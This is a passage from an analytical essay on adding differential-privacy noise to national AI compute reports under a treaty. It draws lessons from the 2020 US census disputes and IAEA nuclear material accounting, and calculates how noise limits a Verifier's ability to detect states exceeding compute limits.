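The Bureau's settings for data on people give a ρ of 2.56. This is equivalent to a μ of about 2.26, close to the 2.28 that Webb and colleagues used in their test on employment records. A reader who knew everyone else's answers, and who initially thought two versions of one person's record equally likely, could pick the right version at most 87 per cent of the time. The same settings give an ε of 17.14, which appears to offer no protection because it allows a report to multiply a reader's odds by about 28 million, but ε is a poor summary of the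 bell-curve noise the Bureau used.

The census protected some facts more than others. Only about 4 per cent of the privacy-loss budget for people went to the block level. A reader trying to tell which of two blocks in the same block group a person lived in could use only that part, and would be right at most 59 per cent of the time. A compute treaty could divide its budget the same way, with more accurate figures for regions than for districts, where a single site would be easier to recognise.

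These calculations apply only to facts that the invariants do not already reveal. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026), in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, warn against comparing privacy budgets without considering which figures each method leaves exact. They show that a form of swapping can satisfy a version of differential privacy if the definition treats everything the swaps leave unchanged as given. Swapping's nominal privacy loss could be lower than TopDown's, but it would publish many more exact figures. Two states could therefore declare the same ε under a treaty and have very different levels of protection.

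### How much the noise changed the figures

Christopher Kenny and colleagues published an early study of redistricting in 2021, using the test data with a total ε of 12.2. They found that TopDown systematically undercounted voting precincts with a mix of races or of party supporters, and that some districts drawn from its data would probably breach the legal requirement of equal population. The bias came from the adjustments TopDown makes after adding noise, since purely random errors would not favour one type of precinct. For instance, raising negative counts to zero adds people to the smallest groups, and because the totals are fixed, larger groups must lose the same number.

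The Bureau adopted its larger final budget soon after that study first appeared. By contrast, other researchers who examined reconstructed data for Texas found that mapmakers could still draw districts with acceptably balanced populations and detect racially polarised voting.

*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023), by several members of Kenny's team, found that TopDown's raw noisy counts contained too much noise to be useful directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. The adjustments removed most of that noise, and the final figures were about as accurate as those from swapping. Errors from either method were generally no larger than other errors in the census, but could be substantial in places with few people.

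*Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) supports this comparison. An earlier analysis had found large relative errors in TopDown's counts of small racial groups in rural areas. The paper repeated that analysis for swapping and found similar errors. Swapping may have distorted the censuses of 1990 to 2010 as much as noise distorted the 2020 census, but users could not easily tell because the Bureau kept the details secret.

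The noise had less effect on larger groups. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) cites a Census Bureau analysis of block groups with 450 to 499 residents. In 95 per cent of them, the Bureau's TopDown algorithm changed the largest demographic group's share of the population by no more than 5 percentage points.

That 2024 paper is mainly concerned with rules that have sharp thresholds, where even small errors can matter. Courts usually accept state legislative districts if the largest and smallest differ in population by less than 10 per cent of the average. A plan drawn just inside the threshold using noisy data might be outside it according to the exact data. The paper's tests of millions of computer-generated plans showed that mapmakers could largely avoid the problem by aiming for a slightly stricter target. A country subject to a compute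 limit could leave a similar margin, but it would have to give up some hardware, whereas a mapmaker only has to move a boundary.

Noise may also matter less than errors already in the data. Steed's *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* examined education funding that depends on census data. It found that existing errors misdirected far more money than adding differentially private noise would, and that these errors particularly harmed marginalised groups.

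In a broader test published in October 2026, Alessandro Acquisti, Ryan Steed and Eduardo Abraham Schnadower Mustri checked whether 303 findings from 93 published social science studies would survive differential privacy. According to MIT Sloan's *New research finds privacy protections preserve most social science findings*, about 91 per cent of the conclusions held under commonly used settings and 77 per cent under much stronger protection. The changes were generally smaller than the differences between original studies and attempts to replicate them. This is good evidence that noise leaves most research usable. It is less reassuring for a compute report, because social scientists mostly look for patterns across many records, while a verdict under a treaty might depend on a single total.

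Better adjustments can still improve the 2020 figures. *Denoising the US Census* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes BlueDown, an algorithm that replaces TopDown's method of reconciling the noisy counts. In tests on 2020 census data, it reduced errors in county figures by race by 21 to 36 per cent, and errors in tract figures by housing type by 38 to 61 per cent. It does not weaken confidentiality, because it uses only counts that already contain noise. If a treaty office published its raw noisy figures as well as an adjusted table, the Verifier could apply better methods as they were developed.

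### Two lawsuits

Alabama sued the Department of Commerce in March 2021, before the Bureau had released any redistricting data. The state argued that the noise would prevent it from drawing fair districts, and it also objected to the late delivery of the data. A panel of three federal judges rejected its request to stop the Bureau in June 2021, and Alabama later dropped the suit. No court ruled on whether the noise was lawful.

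The Census Bureau released the noisy redistricting figures on 12 August 2021, and the dispute stayed mostly among specialists until 2025. That September, two Republican groups in Florida and several of their members filed a new suit, represented by the conservative organisation America First Legal. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, the plaintiffs challenged both differential privacy and imputation, the statistical inference the Bureau used to fill in missing people in dormitories and similar facilities. The next month Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, claimed on social media that a "privacy" formula had scrambled the census and given Democrats extra seats in Congress. Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* reports that his post had more than 8.5 million views.

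The claim was false, because the Bureau adds no noise to the state totals that determine how many seats each state receives. Banks also wrote that the census had "miscounted 14 states". The Bureau's follow-up survey found significant overcounts in eight states and undercounts in six, but these came from errors in counting people, not from added noise. Ruggles, who had criticised the case for differential privacy, told Talking Points Memo that neither noise nor swapping could have affected the allocation of seats.

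The Florida court dismissed the case on 3 February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. Two weeks later the plaintiffs, who by then included Florida congressman Byron Donalds, filed another complaint. America First Legal's *Jurisdictional Statement* to the Supreme Court reproduces the start of this complaint, which lists three legal defects in the census. All three concern the failure to count people directly and the use of imputation, not differential privacy. The plaintiffs argue that the Bureau undercounted Florida by about 760,000 people, and that the state fell 171,561 people short of another House seat.

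On 7 July the court dismissed the new complaint by a majority. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that the disputed methods caused their injury or that a ruling could now repair it. As an alternative ground, the majority found that they had again sued too late. One judge dissented, partly because the majority's reasoning would leave almost no time to challenge a census. The plaintiffs appealed, and in November 2026 Loyola Law School's case page still listed the appeal as pending at the Supreme Court. The appeal concerns standing and deadlines. If the plaintiffs win, the case will resume and will mainly concern imputation.

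### The order of June 2026

Opponents of noise had more success with the government than with the courts. On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce signed Department Administrative Order 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department of Commerce, 2026). The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset. It uses "suppression" and "coarsening" in their usual senses and counts rounding as coarsening.

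The order makes coarsening the preferred method for all statistical products. Agencies may use suppression only as a last resort, when a law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. They may not use noise infusion for any product. The definitions do not make clear whether random rounding counts as permitted rounding or prohibited noise.

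The order covers only what the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis disseminate. It exempts data that they share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and certain products made without protected data for paying clients. The Bureau of Labor Statistics belongs to a different department, so the order does not stop it from adopting the methods that Webb and colleagues proposed for its employment figures. Any conflicting law or regulation overrides the order.

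The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised in August 2026, interprets the ban broadly. The Bureau counts swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion, so it cannot return to its 2010 method either. But the ban applies only to new products, and the Bureau may still use internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more. Its employees may use other methods in papers and conference presentations that carry a disclaimer.

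The Department's stated reason, given by spokesperson Kristen Eichamer, is that "indiscriminate" use of noise has undermined confidence in its statistics and cast doubt on their integrity. Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that she gave no examples when NPR, the US public broadcaster, asked for them. The Bureau also mentions concerns that noise made its figures less accurate and less trustworthy.

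Critics reply that the remaining methods will remove far more information. Abowd, who has left the Bureau, told NPR that the plans for the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign and that coarsening would inevitably reduce detail drastically. He was "pretty sure" that most political mapmakers would find the result unusable. His earlier paper with colleagues on the 2010 census had found that suppressing enough data to protect even partially against reconstruction would make the data useless for redistricting. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University warned that the Bureau might be unable to publish figures for counties with only a few hundred people. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) raises a similar concern about data on minority groups. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and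 Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that data users soon expected the order to affect what they could obtain.

Other critics emphasise confidentiality. Dwork (2026) and other computer scientists argue in an open letter, *An American privacy emergency*, that the order restricts the agencies to techniques from the early 1970s and will lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that banning a method does not remove the tradeoff it was meant to manage. The process also drew criticism. Talking Points Memo reports in *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* that the Department had not asked the public or experts for comments, although the Bureau had done so before earlier changes.

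The critics are probably right about small areas, where suppression and coarsening remove the most detail. The Department's case on integrity is stronger than its vague examples suggest, at least for a figure that someone must check. If a state declares a total between 950,000 and 1,050,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors find 1,200,000, the declaration was false. But if it declares a noisy total of 1,000,000, the same finding may not show whether the report was honest.

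So far, the order has changed plans more than it has changed published figures. The Bureau has described what it expects for each of its main products.

| Product | Expected change |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | Test data for public comment in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey | Gradual move to permitted methods, complete by 2029 |
| Most economic indicators | No change, because they already use suppression |
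| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | Search for an alternative to noise |
| Workforce figures based on state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues where agreements with the states require it, until the parties update them |

The Bureau expects no change in release dates for many other products. It is trying to limit delays to those the order does affect.

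### The exact total

The state totals were exempt from noise because the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for dividing seats in the House of Representatives. Very small differences in those totals can also decide which state gets a seat. New York lost a seat in 2020 that it would have kept if the census had counted 89 more people there. Random errors of even a hundred people in each state's total could have changed which state got that seat.

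Some figures with legal consequences contained noise. States used noisy block counts to draw their congressional districts, which must have almost equal populations. The districts were equal according to the published figures but probably not according to the confidential ones. This worked because every party to a redistricting dispute used the same official figures and none could see the exact ones. A treaty could likewise make the published total the legal test of compliance, but its parties would care about the actual number of chips, which they might be able to estimate for themselves.

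If a treaty followed the precedent for state totals, it would leave the national total exact and add noise only to the table underneath. In a census, publishing an exact total gives up little privacy. A reader would need to know about all the other 577,000 or so residents of Wyoming, the least populous state, to find out from its total alone whether one person lived there. In the invented country, a reader who knew the sizes of just seven sites could work out the eighth by subtraction.

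Suppose the invented country declares its exact total of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and adds noise with a standard deviation of 25,000 to each of the four inner cells. A reader who knows all the other sites could then find a site of 25,000 by subtraction, so the office can promise only to make it hard to tell which cell the site belongs in. Moving the site from one cell to another leaves the total unchanged but alters two noisy cells, so μ is √2, or about 1.4. A reader who starts with even odds between two cells could pick the right one up to 76 per cent of the time.

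Readers who know nothing about individual sites can also use the exact total to reduce the noise. They can subtract it from the sum of the noisy cells to find the combined error, then spread that error across the four cells. This modestly weakens protection, lowering the standard deviation for each cell from 25,000 to about 21,700. The exemption could therefore suit a state that mainly wants to obscure how its compute is distributed, but not one that wants to keep the total secret. It also would not reliably hide a government site from a rival that already has a good inventory of the commercial sites.

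### Acceptance and withdrawal

Swapping and noise seem to have caused errors of similar size, but only noise caused a national dispute. In *Differential Perspectives*, Boyd and Sarathy attribute the hostility partly to differential privacy exposing uncertainty that had always existed in the census. Users had treated block counts as exact, and they trusted both the figures and the Bureau less after it announced random errors. Boyd and Sarathy doubt that better explanations or technical fixes would be enough to restore that trust.

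Keeping the noise secret would be a poor alternative for a treaty, because a state that discovered undisclosed errors in a rival's declarations would reasonably suspect fraud. The parties would have to agree on the noise openly, and probably practise with test data before the first real declaration, as the Bureau did. People could still blame the noise for unrelated errors, as Banks did with the 14 states, and a government that had missed some of its chips in a count could do the same.

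The order also shows how easily a government can withdraw a method between reports. The Secretary of Commerce needed only an administrative order to do so, and a later administration could revoke that order before the 2030 census.

A sudden change could also undermine the protection of a series of compute reports. Suppose the invented country's total stays at 1,000,000 and it publishes quarterly reports for five years, each with an independent error of 158,000, as in the ten-year plan. A reader who averaged all 20 could estimate the total to within about 69,000 with 95 per cent confidence. If a new government then banned noise and rounded the next total to the nearest 100,000, that single report would reveal more than the previous 20 combined, because it would place the total within 50,000 of 1,000,000 with certainty.

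A change of method would also cause trouble for the Verifier. If the last noisy report were 1,150,000 and the first rounded one were 1,000,000, the apparent fall of 150,000 would be entirely due to the change. A rival might suspect that the state had changed methods to hide something.

Despite the ban, the Bureau still adds noise to the workforce figures where its agreements with individual states require it, and only the parties to an agreement can change its terms. A compute treaty could offer a similar partial remedy by specifying the method, its settings and the privacy budget, and by requiring notice and consent before any change. A government could still leave the treaty, but altering its reports by administrative order while remaining a party would violate it.

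## How noise limits the detection of violations

If a treaty fixed the amount of noise in compute reports, that privacy setting alone would cap the chance of using the reports to detect a violation, however skilled the Verifier was.

### The Verifier's test

Suppose again that each state may hold up to one million H100-equivalents, and that the Verifier sees only a noisy national total. The Verifier has to distinguish a state at the limit from one that exceeds it by some amount, V. The test has to be fair to the state at the limit, because that is the compliant state hardest to distinguish from a violator.

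Before any reports arrive, the Verifier decides which results will raise an alarm, normally everything above a certain threshold. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a state at the limit triggers an alarm, and the detection probability is the probability that a state exceeding the limit by V triggers one. Lowering the threshold raises both. A Verifier that ignored the reports and accused one state in 20 at random would have a false-alarm rate and a detection probability of 5 per cent each, so reports are useful only if they make the detection probability higher than the false-alarm rate.

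The calculations below assume that the office adds noise to the true total. A state that lies about the total poses a different problem, discussed in the comparison with nuclear inspections.

### A ceiling on detection

The definition of ε-differential privacy covers every set of possible results, including the set that raises an alarm. It also covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. If V is no larger than the protected difference, D, then the data of a state at the limit and the data of the same state with V more are neighbours. Putting both into the definition gives

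detection probability ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate

At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the Verifier can therefore catch at most 13.6 per cent of such breaches if ε is 1. If ε is 0.1, it can catch at most 5.5 per cent, barely more than the 5 per cent it would catch by raising alarms at random.

Applying the definition to the results that do not raise an alarm gives another ceiling, which matters when ε is large:

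detection probability ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

With ε = 4, the noise limits detection to about 98 per cent of breaches. To catch 95 per cent of breaches with 5 per cent false alarms, ε must be at least 2.94. At that setting, a rival who started with even odds on whether a protected site existed could become 95 per cent sure. The parties cannot give the Verifier that much certainty about a breach of size D without allowing the rival as much about a site of the same size.

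The derivation holds however the Verifier chose its alarm results, so the ceiling applies to any test that uses only the noisy report. Only other evidence can raise it, not a better statistical model or more computing power. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) presents this limit as another way to interpret the privacy budget: any test for whether a record was in the data must have either many false positives or low "power", the statistical term for detection probability. In that paper an attacker runs the test, but the same limit applies to a Verifier.

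The ceiling on detection applies to every procedure that satisfies the definition, but *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that some procedures have even lower detection rates. The Laplace mechanism can reach the ceiling. With D = 400,000 and ε = 1, an alarm threshold with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would be 921,000 above the limit, and a state that exceeded the limit by 400,000 would trigger the alarm 13.6 per cent of the time.

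An alarm would also be a weak basis for accusing a government. If the Verifier initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a state has committed a breach no larger than D, an alarm with ε = 1 can raise that chance to at most 12.5 per cent.

Larger breaches are easier to find. If V is twice D, the factor becomes e^(2ε), and the ceiling for ε = 1 rises from 13.6 to 37 per cent. The office can therefore hide small differences and still let the Verifier find large breaches, provided that the breaches that matter are several times larger than the differences it needs to hide.

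### Detection with Gaussian noise

For Gaussian noise, Webb and colleagues give the corresponding ceiling in terms of μ. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the reverse calculation. Then

detection probability ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate) + μ)

for a breach of size D. For a breach m times as large, m × μ replaces μ. When the office adds Gaussian noise directly to the total, a Verifier with a simple alarm line can reach this ceiling.

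At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, Φ⁻¹ is −1.645. With μ = 1, the Verifier would catch 26 per cent of breaches of size D. To catch 95 per cent, it needs the breach to exceed the alarm line by another 1.645 standard deviations. The smallest detectable excess is then

V = 3.29 × σ = 3.29 × D ÷ μ

The next table applies this to four amounts of noise calculated earlier. The first hides site sizes to within 25,000, the second spreads that protection over 40 quarterly reports, the third hides a fifth of the national total, and the last hides a site of 400,000.

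| Invented country, one report, 5% false alarms | σ = 25,000 | σ = 158,000 | σ = 200,000 | σ = 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting an excess of 25,000 | 26% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Excess of 100,000 | 99% | 16% | 13% | 8% |
| Excess of 200,000 | almost 100% | 35% | 26% | 13% |
| Excess of 400,000 | almost 100% | 81% | 64% | 26% |
| Smallest excess detected 95% of the time | 82,000 | 520,000 | 658,000 | 1,316,000 |

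Noise that hides site sizes to within 25,000 still leaves a useful test. The invented country could exceed its limit by 8 per cent before the Verifier was likely to notice, which many treaties could tolerate. Adding enough noise to hide the largest site would make the test too weak to be useful, because the smallest detectable excess would be larger than the limit itself. The country could hold more than twice its allowance and still have a fair chance of escaping detection.

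The 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 95 per cent detection rate are conventions. If the parties thought an even chance of detection would deter cheating, V would be half as large, or about 41,000 with σ = 25,000. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and 95 per cent detection, V would be about 99,000.

The formula is most useful for finding the largest σ that still allows a breach of a given size to be detected. If the parties agreed that no breach above 50,000 should go unnoticed, σ could be at most about 15,200. With μ = 1, the same limit would apply to D. Of the invented country's eight sites, only the government's site of 15,000 in the South would be small enough to be protected at that level.

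### Alarm lines and false alarms

Gaussian noise is as likely to raise a figure as to lower it, so if the Verifier used the limit of one million as its alarm line, it would falsely accuse a compliant state exactly at the limit half the time. To reduce that false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, the Verifier has to set the line 1.645 standard deviations above the limit, at about 1,041,000 when σ is 25,000. A state whose true total was 1,041,000 would then go undetected half the time.

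False alarms would still be frequent. Ten states at the limit that reported quarterly would send 40 reports a year, and 5 per cent of these, or two on average, would be false alarms. With independent noise, each state would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. Changing the amount of noise would not change these figures, because the alarm line moves with it. At σ = 158,000, the line would be at 1,260,000 and the ten states would still average two false alarms a year.

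A higher line would reduce false alarms but increase V. To give each state at the limit only a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm in ten years, the parties would have to set the false-alarm rate for one report at about 0.13 per cent. This would put the line at 1,075,000 and raise V from 82,000 to about 117,000.

If the office used the same noise in several reports, the average number of false alarms would stay the same, but they would cluster, because one unlucky draw could put a country above the line for several quarters. Permanent factors for each site would be worse. A country whose factors raised its total by 5 per cent would report 1,050,000 every quarter while holding 1,000,000, and would look like a persistent violator. If the factors lowered its total by 5 per cent, it could hold 1,050,000 indefinitely and still report less than the limit.

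A state could cut its false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.4 per cent by staying below the limit, at 975,000 H100-equivalents. The treaty could also shift the burden onto states by placing the alarm line at the limit. A state would then have to stay at or below 959,000 to keep its false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, and the Verifier would detect a total of 1,041,000 with 95 per cent probability. The uncertain zone would still be 82,000 wide, but half of it would lie below the limit, so compliant states would have to forgo 41,000 H100-equivalents that the treaty allows.

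### How long a breach stays hidden

The privacy budget also limits what the Verifier can learn from a series of reports. With the ten-year plan's independent noise (σ = 158,000), a breach must be about 520,000 to be detectable in one report. If the breach stays constant, the Verifier can average the reports, and the smallest detectable breach falls by a factor of the square root of the number of reports, to 260,000 after four and 82,000 after all forty.

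The matrix-factorisation method uses the same budget but shares noise between reports. The table compares the two methods for a country that would be exactly at the limit without its breach, which is already present in the first report.

| Invented country, D = 25,000 and total μ = 1 over ten years | After 1 report | After 4 (one year) | After 16 (four years) | After 40 (ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
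| Independent noise | 520,000 | 260,000 | 130,000 | 82,000 |
| Matrix factorisation | 123,000 | 101,000 | 88,000 | 82,000 |

Under both methods, the smallest breach the Verifier can eventually find from the reports is 82,000, because the budget sets that limit. The pattern of the noise affects how soon the Verifier can find a breach. For a treaty, faster detection is a much better reason to share noise than the accuracy of any single figure, since with independent noise a breach of 200,000 could continue for almost two years before the Verifier had a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

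These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that the Verifier runs only one test, at a time chosen in advance. If it tested every quarter, it would have more chances to raise a false alarm and would need a higher threshold. It also would not know when a breach began. Suppose a state complied for nine years and cheated in the tenth. With independent noise, averaging the last four reports would reveal an excess of 260,000, but averaging all forty would dilute the breach so much that the excess would have to be about 820,000 to be detected.

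Nuclear accountants use sequential tests to detect losses when they don't know the starting date. One such test, Page's test, keeps a running tally of how far each result exceeds a reference level. The tally restarts from zero whenever it would become negative, so years of good behaviour cannot offset a later loss, and the test raises an alarm when the tally passes a set threshold. Beedgen's *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* describes a computer program that detects losses by applying this and other tests to a series of measurements from a nuclear plant. A Verifier could use the same tests on compute reports, but the privacy budget would still limit what they could detect.

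### What rounding would allow

Rounding avoids random false alarms. If the invented country rounded its total to the nearest 100,000, it would declare 1,000,000 every quarter, and no chance error would put it over the limit. But a true total of 1,049,000 would also be reported as 1,000,000, so every state would know that it could exceed the limit by just under 50,000 without the report showing it.

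With noise of 25,000 and an alarm line at 1,041,000, a total of 1,049,000 would raise an alarm 62 per cent of the time, and further noisy reports would add evidence. If totals were instead rounded to the nearest 100,000, this one would always be reported as 1,000,000, so a country could know in advance that a violation this small would go undetected, however many reports it filed.

The parties could remove the allowance by always rounding up. A total of 1,000,000 would stay the same, but 1,000,001 would become 1,100,000. The Verifier would then detect every honestly reported breach without any false alarms from chance. No ε-differentially private report can match this, because if the false-alarm rate is zero, the probability of detecting a breach of up to D is also zero.

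Rounding up can expose a violation only because it reveals which side of the limit the total is on, as does a range that ends exactly at the limit. But it leaves no room for honest mistakes. If a country's total was exactly at the limit and officials counted one chip twice, their declaration would rise by 100,000.

### Lessons from nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors have long had to judge compliance from uncertain totals. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines "material unaccounted for" (MUF) as the difference between the amount of nuclear material that a plant's books say it should have and the amount that its operator finds when taking stock:

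MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never exactly zero, even if nobody has stolen anything, because measurements contain errors. Inspectors estimate the standard deviation of MUF and check whether the figure is too far from zero for measurement error to explain, often using a threshold of two or three standard deviations. The glossary gives 1 per cent as an example of a false-alarm rate.

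The IAEA also defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. Whether accounting can detect a loss of that size depends on how much material passes through the plant. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 per cent for the material balance of a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel.

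At a fixed percentage uncertainty, the smallest detectable loss of plutonium grows with the amount a plant handles, but the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. According to *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium by the campaign group CNIC, the Tokai plant separated 259 kilograms in 2004, and its larger successor at Rokkasho was due to separate about 3.5 tonnes during tests. If the 1 per cent uncertainty applied to each amount as a single balance, the smallest loss detectable at the 5 and 95 per cent rates would be about 8.5 kilograms at Tokai, close to one significant quantity, and about 115 kilograms at Rokkasho, or 14 significant quantities.

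Suppose a compute treaty set noise as a percentage of the limit and later raised the limit. The relative error would stay the same, but the amount by which a country could exceed the limit undetected would grow in proportion to the limit.

In a 1990 paper, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned whether the IAEA's safeguards at such plants worked. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits his paper and the technical and political obstacles it described. Inspectors have nevertheless continued to use material accounting, along with seals, cameras and visits. Uncertain totals can evidently be part of a working system, but this is poor evidence that they would be enough alone.

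The comparison also counts against adding noise to compute reports. The IAEA distinguishes plants that process loose material from those that hold only separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. For items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for investigation. Chips are also items that a state can in principle count exactly, so deliberate noise would add uncertainty that nuclear inspectors accept only where they cannot avoid it. Better instruments can reduce measurement error, but only a change in the privacy settings can reduce deliberate noise. The one advantage of deliberate noise is that its standard deviation is known exactly, while inspectors have to estimate that of their measurement error.

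#### How quickly detection must come

The IAEA considers a test to have failed if it finds a loss too late. Its 2001 glossary set a detection goal of one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for material that would need more processing before it could be used in a weapon. These goals were meant to roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb.

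Extra chips need no such conversion. If 260,000 H100-equivalents worked together without loss, they would need a little over an hour to complete a training run large enough to be banned under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. With independent noise under the ten-year budget, the Verifier would need a year of reports to detect that many extra chips.

The delay matters less than this suggests, because the million H100-equivalents that the treaty allows could complete the same run faster. A cap on total compute cannot prevent a single run of that size, so other rules would have to do that. The cap limits how much work a state can do over months and years. In the year before detection, an excess of 260,000 H100-equivalents would give the invented country 26 per cent more computing than its allowance. Negotiators would have to decide whether that was tolerable before they chose a privacy budget.

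#### Hiding in the noise and lying

The IAEA distinguishes two ways to conceal a theft of nuclear material. In "diversion into MUF", the thief removes material and lets the accounts show the loss, hoping inspectors will attribute it to measurement error. In "diversion into D", the thief leaves the accounts unchanged, so they still list material that is gone. Inspectors can discover this only by measuring the containers and comparing the results with the operator's figures. D here means the difference between those two sets of figures, not the protected difference.

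A state that exceeds a compute limit could give the office its true total and rely on the noise to hide the excess. Every document would then be truthful, and the detection probabilities above would apply. The state could instead tell the office that its total was 1,000,000 when it was really 1,500,000. The noisy report would then look exactly like a compliant state's, and no test of the report would find the breach, however little noise the report contained. The tests therefore work only if someone makes sure that the office receives the true total.

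Noise also makes under-reporting harder to prove. Suppose a country declares a noisy total of 1,000,000 and inspectors then count 1,060,000. If the noise has a standard deviation of 25,000, an honest report would be that low or lower about once in 120 times, so the gap is strong evidence of a lie but not proof. If the standard deviation is 158,000, an honest report would be that low or lower about 35 per cent of the time, so the gap does not show that the country lied.

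### Noisy reports as a screen

A noisy report need not prove a violation to be useful, since an alarm could lead only to an inspection. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, as long as states let them in. A false alarm would then waste some time and cause some embarrassment, but it would not lead to an accusation.

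The IAEA already investigates discrepancies in stages. Under its 2001 glossary, an inconsistency in the records becomes a possible "anomaly" if it involves a significant quantity of nuclear material or more, and inspectors first look for an innocent explanation. If the state's information remains inadequate, the agency can consult the state and carry out a special inspection.

Because false alarms would do less harm, the Verifier could lower its alarm threshold. The table shows how much this would help with ten states at the limit, each reporting quarterly.

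| False-alarm rate | Needless inspections a year | Smallest excess detected 95% of the time, σ = 25,000 | Same, σ = 158,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 82,000 | 520,000 |
| 20% | 8 | 62,000 | 393,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 41,000 | 260,000 |

Accepting ten times as many needless inspections would only halve the smallest excess the Verifier could detect. With the larger amount of noise, the Verifier would inspect half of all reports and still often miss a breach of 200,000.

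If inspectors chose 5 per cent of reports at random and always counted correctly, they would find 5 per cent of breaches. Under ε-differential privacy, using the noisy reports to choose which states to inspect could find at most e^ε times as many breaches of up to D, for the same number of inspections of compliant states. The gain is at most 172 per cent if ε is 1, but only 11 per cent if ε is 0.1. With strong privacy, a treaty's budget might be better spent on a few more random inspections than on a noisy reporting system.

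Random inspections also work against a state that lies to the office. Such a state's reports would trigger no more alarms than those of a state at the limit, so a treaty that used a screen would still need some inspections chosen independently of the screen. For a related reason, the IAEA makes some visits at short notice on randomly chosen dates, so that operators cannot prepare for them.

Inspectors would not know from an alarm about a national total where to go. In the invented country, they might have to count the chips at all eight sites at nearly the same time. Otherwise, the government could move chips from an uncounted site to one they had already counted. The IAEA has the same concern about plants that "borrow" material from each other, and sometimes inspects several at once. Counting known sites would also miss any chips at a secret one.

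The screen could weaken the privacy the noise was meant to provide. Suppose the invented country, with a true total of 1,000,000, published a noisy figure of 1,060,000 with σ = 25,000. Inspectors visited, and the Verifier announced that the country had complied. A rival would then know that the total was no more than 1,000,000 and that the noise had raised it by at least 60,000. Errors much larger than that are very rare. If the rival had considered all totals equally plausible beforehand, it could now be 95 per cent sure that the true total was between 976,000 and 1,000,000, a range a quarter as wide as it could have calculated from the noisy report alone.

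The calculation of μ does not cover this leak, because the announcement depends on an exact count. The Verifier could keep inspection results secret, but a state that had publicly triggered an alarm would probably want to be cleared publicly. The Verifier could also announce inspections without saying whether an alarm or a lottery had caused them, but anyone who could see the published figure and the alarm line could usually guess.

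Critics of nuclear safeguards caution against relying on other measures to compensate for uncertain totals. CNIC reports the Japanese government's position that material balances are only one of several safeguards, alongside surveillance and seals, but replies that balances remain the core of the system. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center similarly warns the IAEA against pursuing its newer, integrated approach at the expense of basic accounting. In a compute treaty, how far other measures could compensate for a noisy total would depend on inspectors' access. If inspectors could visit every site often and keep exact counts, the noisy total would add almost nothing to detection and would mainly inform other readers. If inspections were rare, detection would depend more on the noisy total, and the parties could tolerate much less noise.

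## Who draws the noise and who sees the exact figures

A Verifier can calculate how often an honest noisy report would mislead it, but only if the noise is random. Readers of a census can usually assume it is, because a statistical office gains little from making a town look larger or smaller. But a state that declares its compute has an obvious interest in a lower figure, and it could pass off an understatement as noise.

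### Blaming chance

Noise makes under-reporting harder to prove, and a state that adds its own noise could exploit this. Suppose the invented country secretly grows to 1,200,000 H100-equivalents and is supposed to add noise with a standard deviation of 158,000. It could publish 1,000,000 and, if caught, blame a random error of −200,000, since random noise would lower the figure by at least that much about one time in ten. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, call this a "perfect alibi", because the publisher must keep the noise secret and so can't be asked to reveal it.

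Noise becomes a less plausible excuse for low figures as reports accumulate. If the country's quarterly reports averaged 1,000,000 over four years and inspectors established that it had held 1,200,000 throughout, the 16 errors would have to average −200,000. If the noise in each report were independent, the chance of this would be about one in five million. But inspectors would rarely know the true total for so many past quarters, and a long run of low figures would be less suspicious if the reports shared noise.

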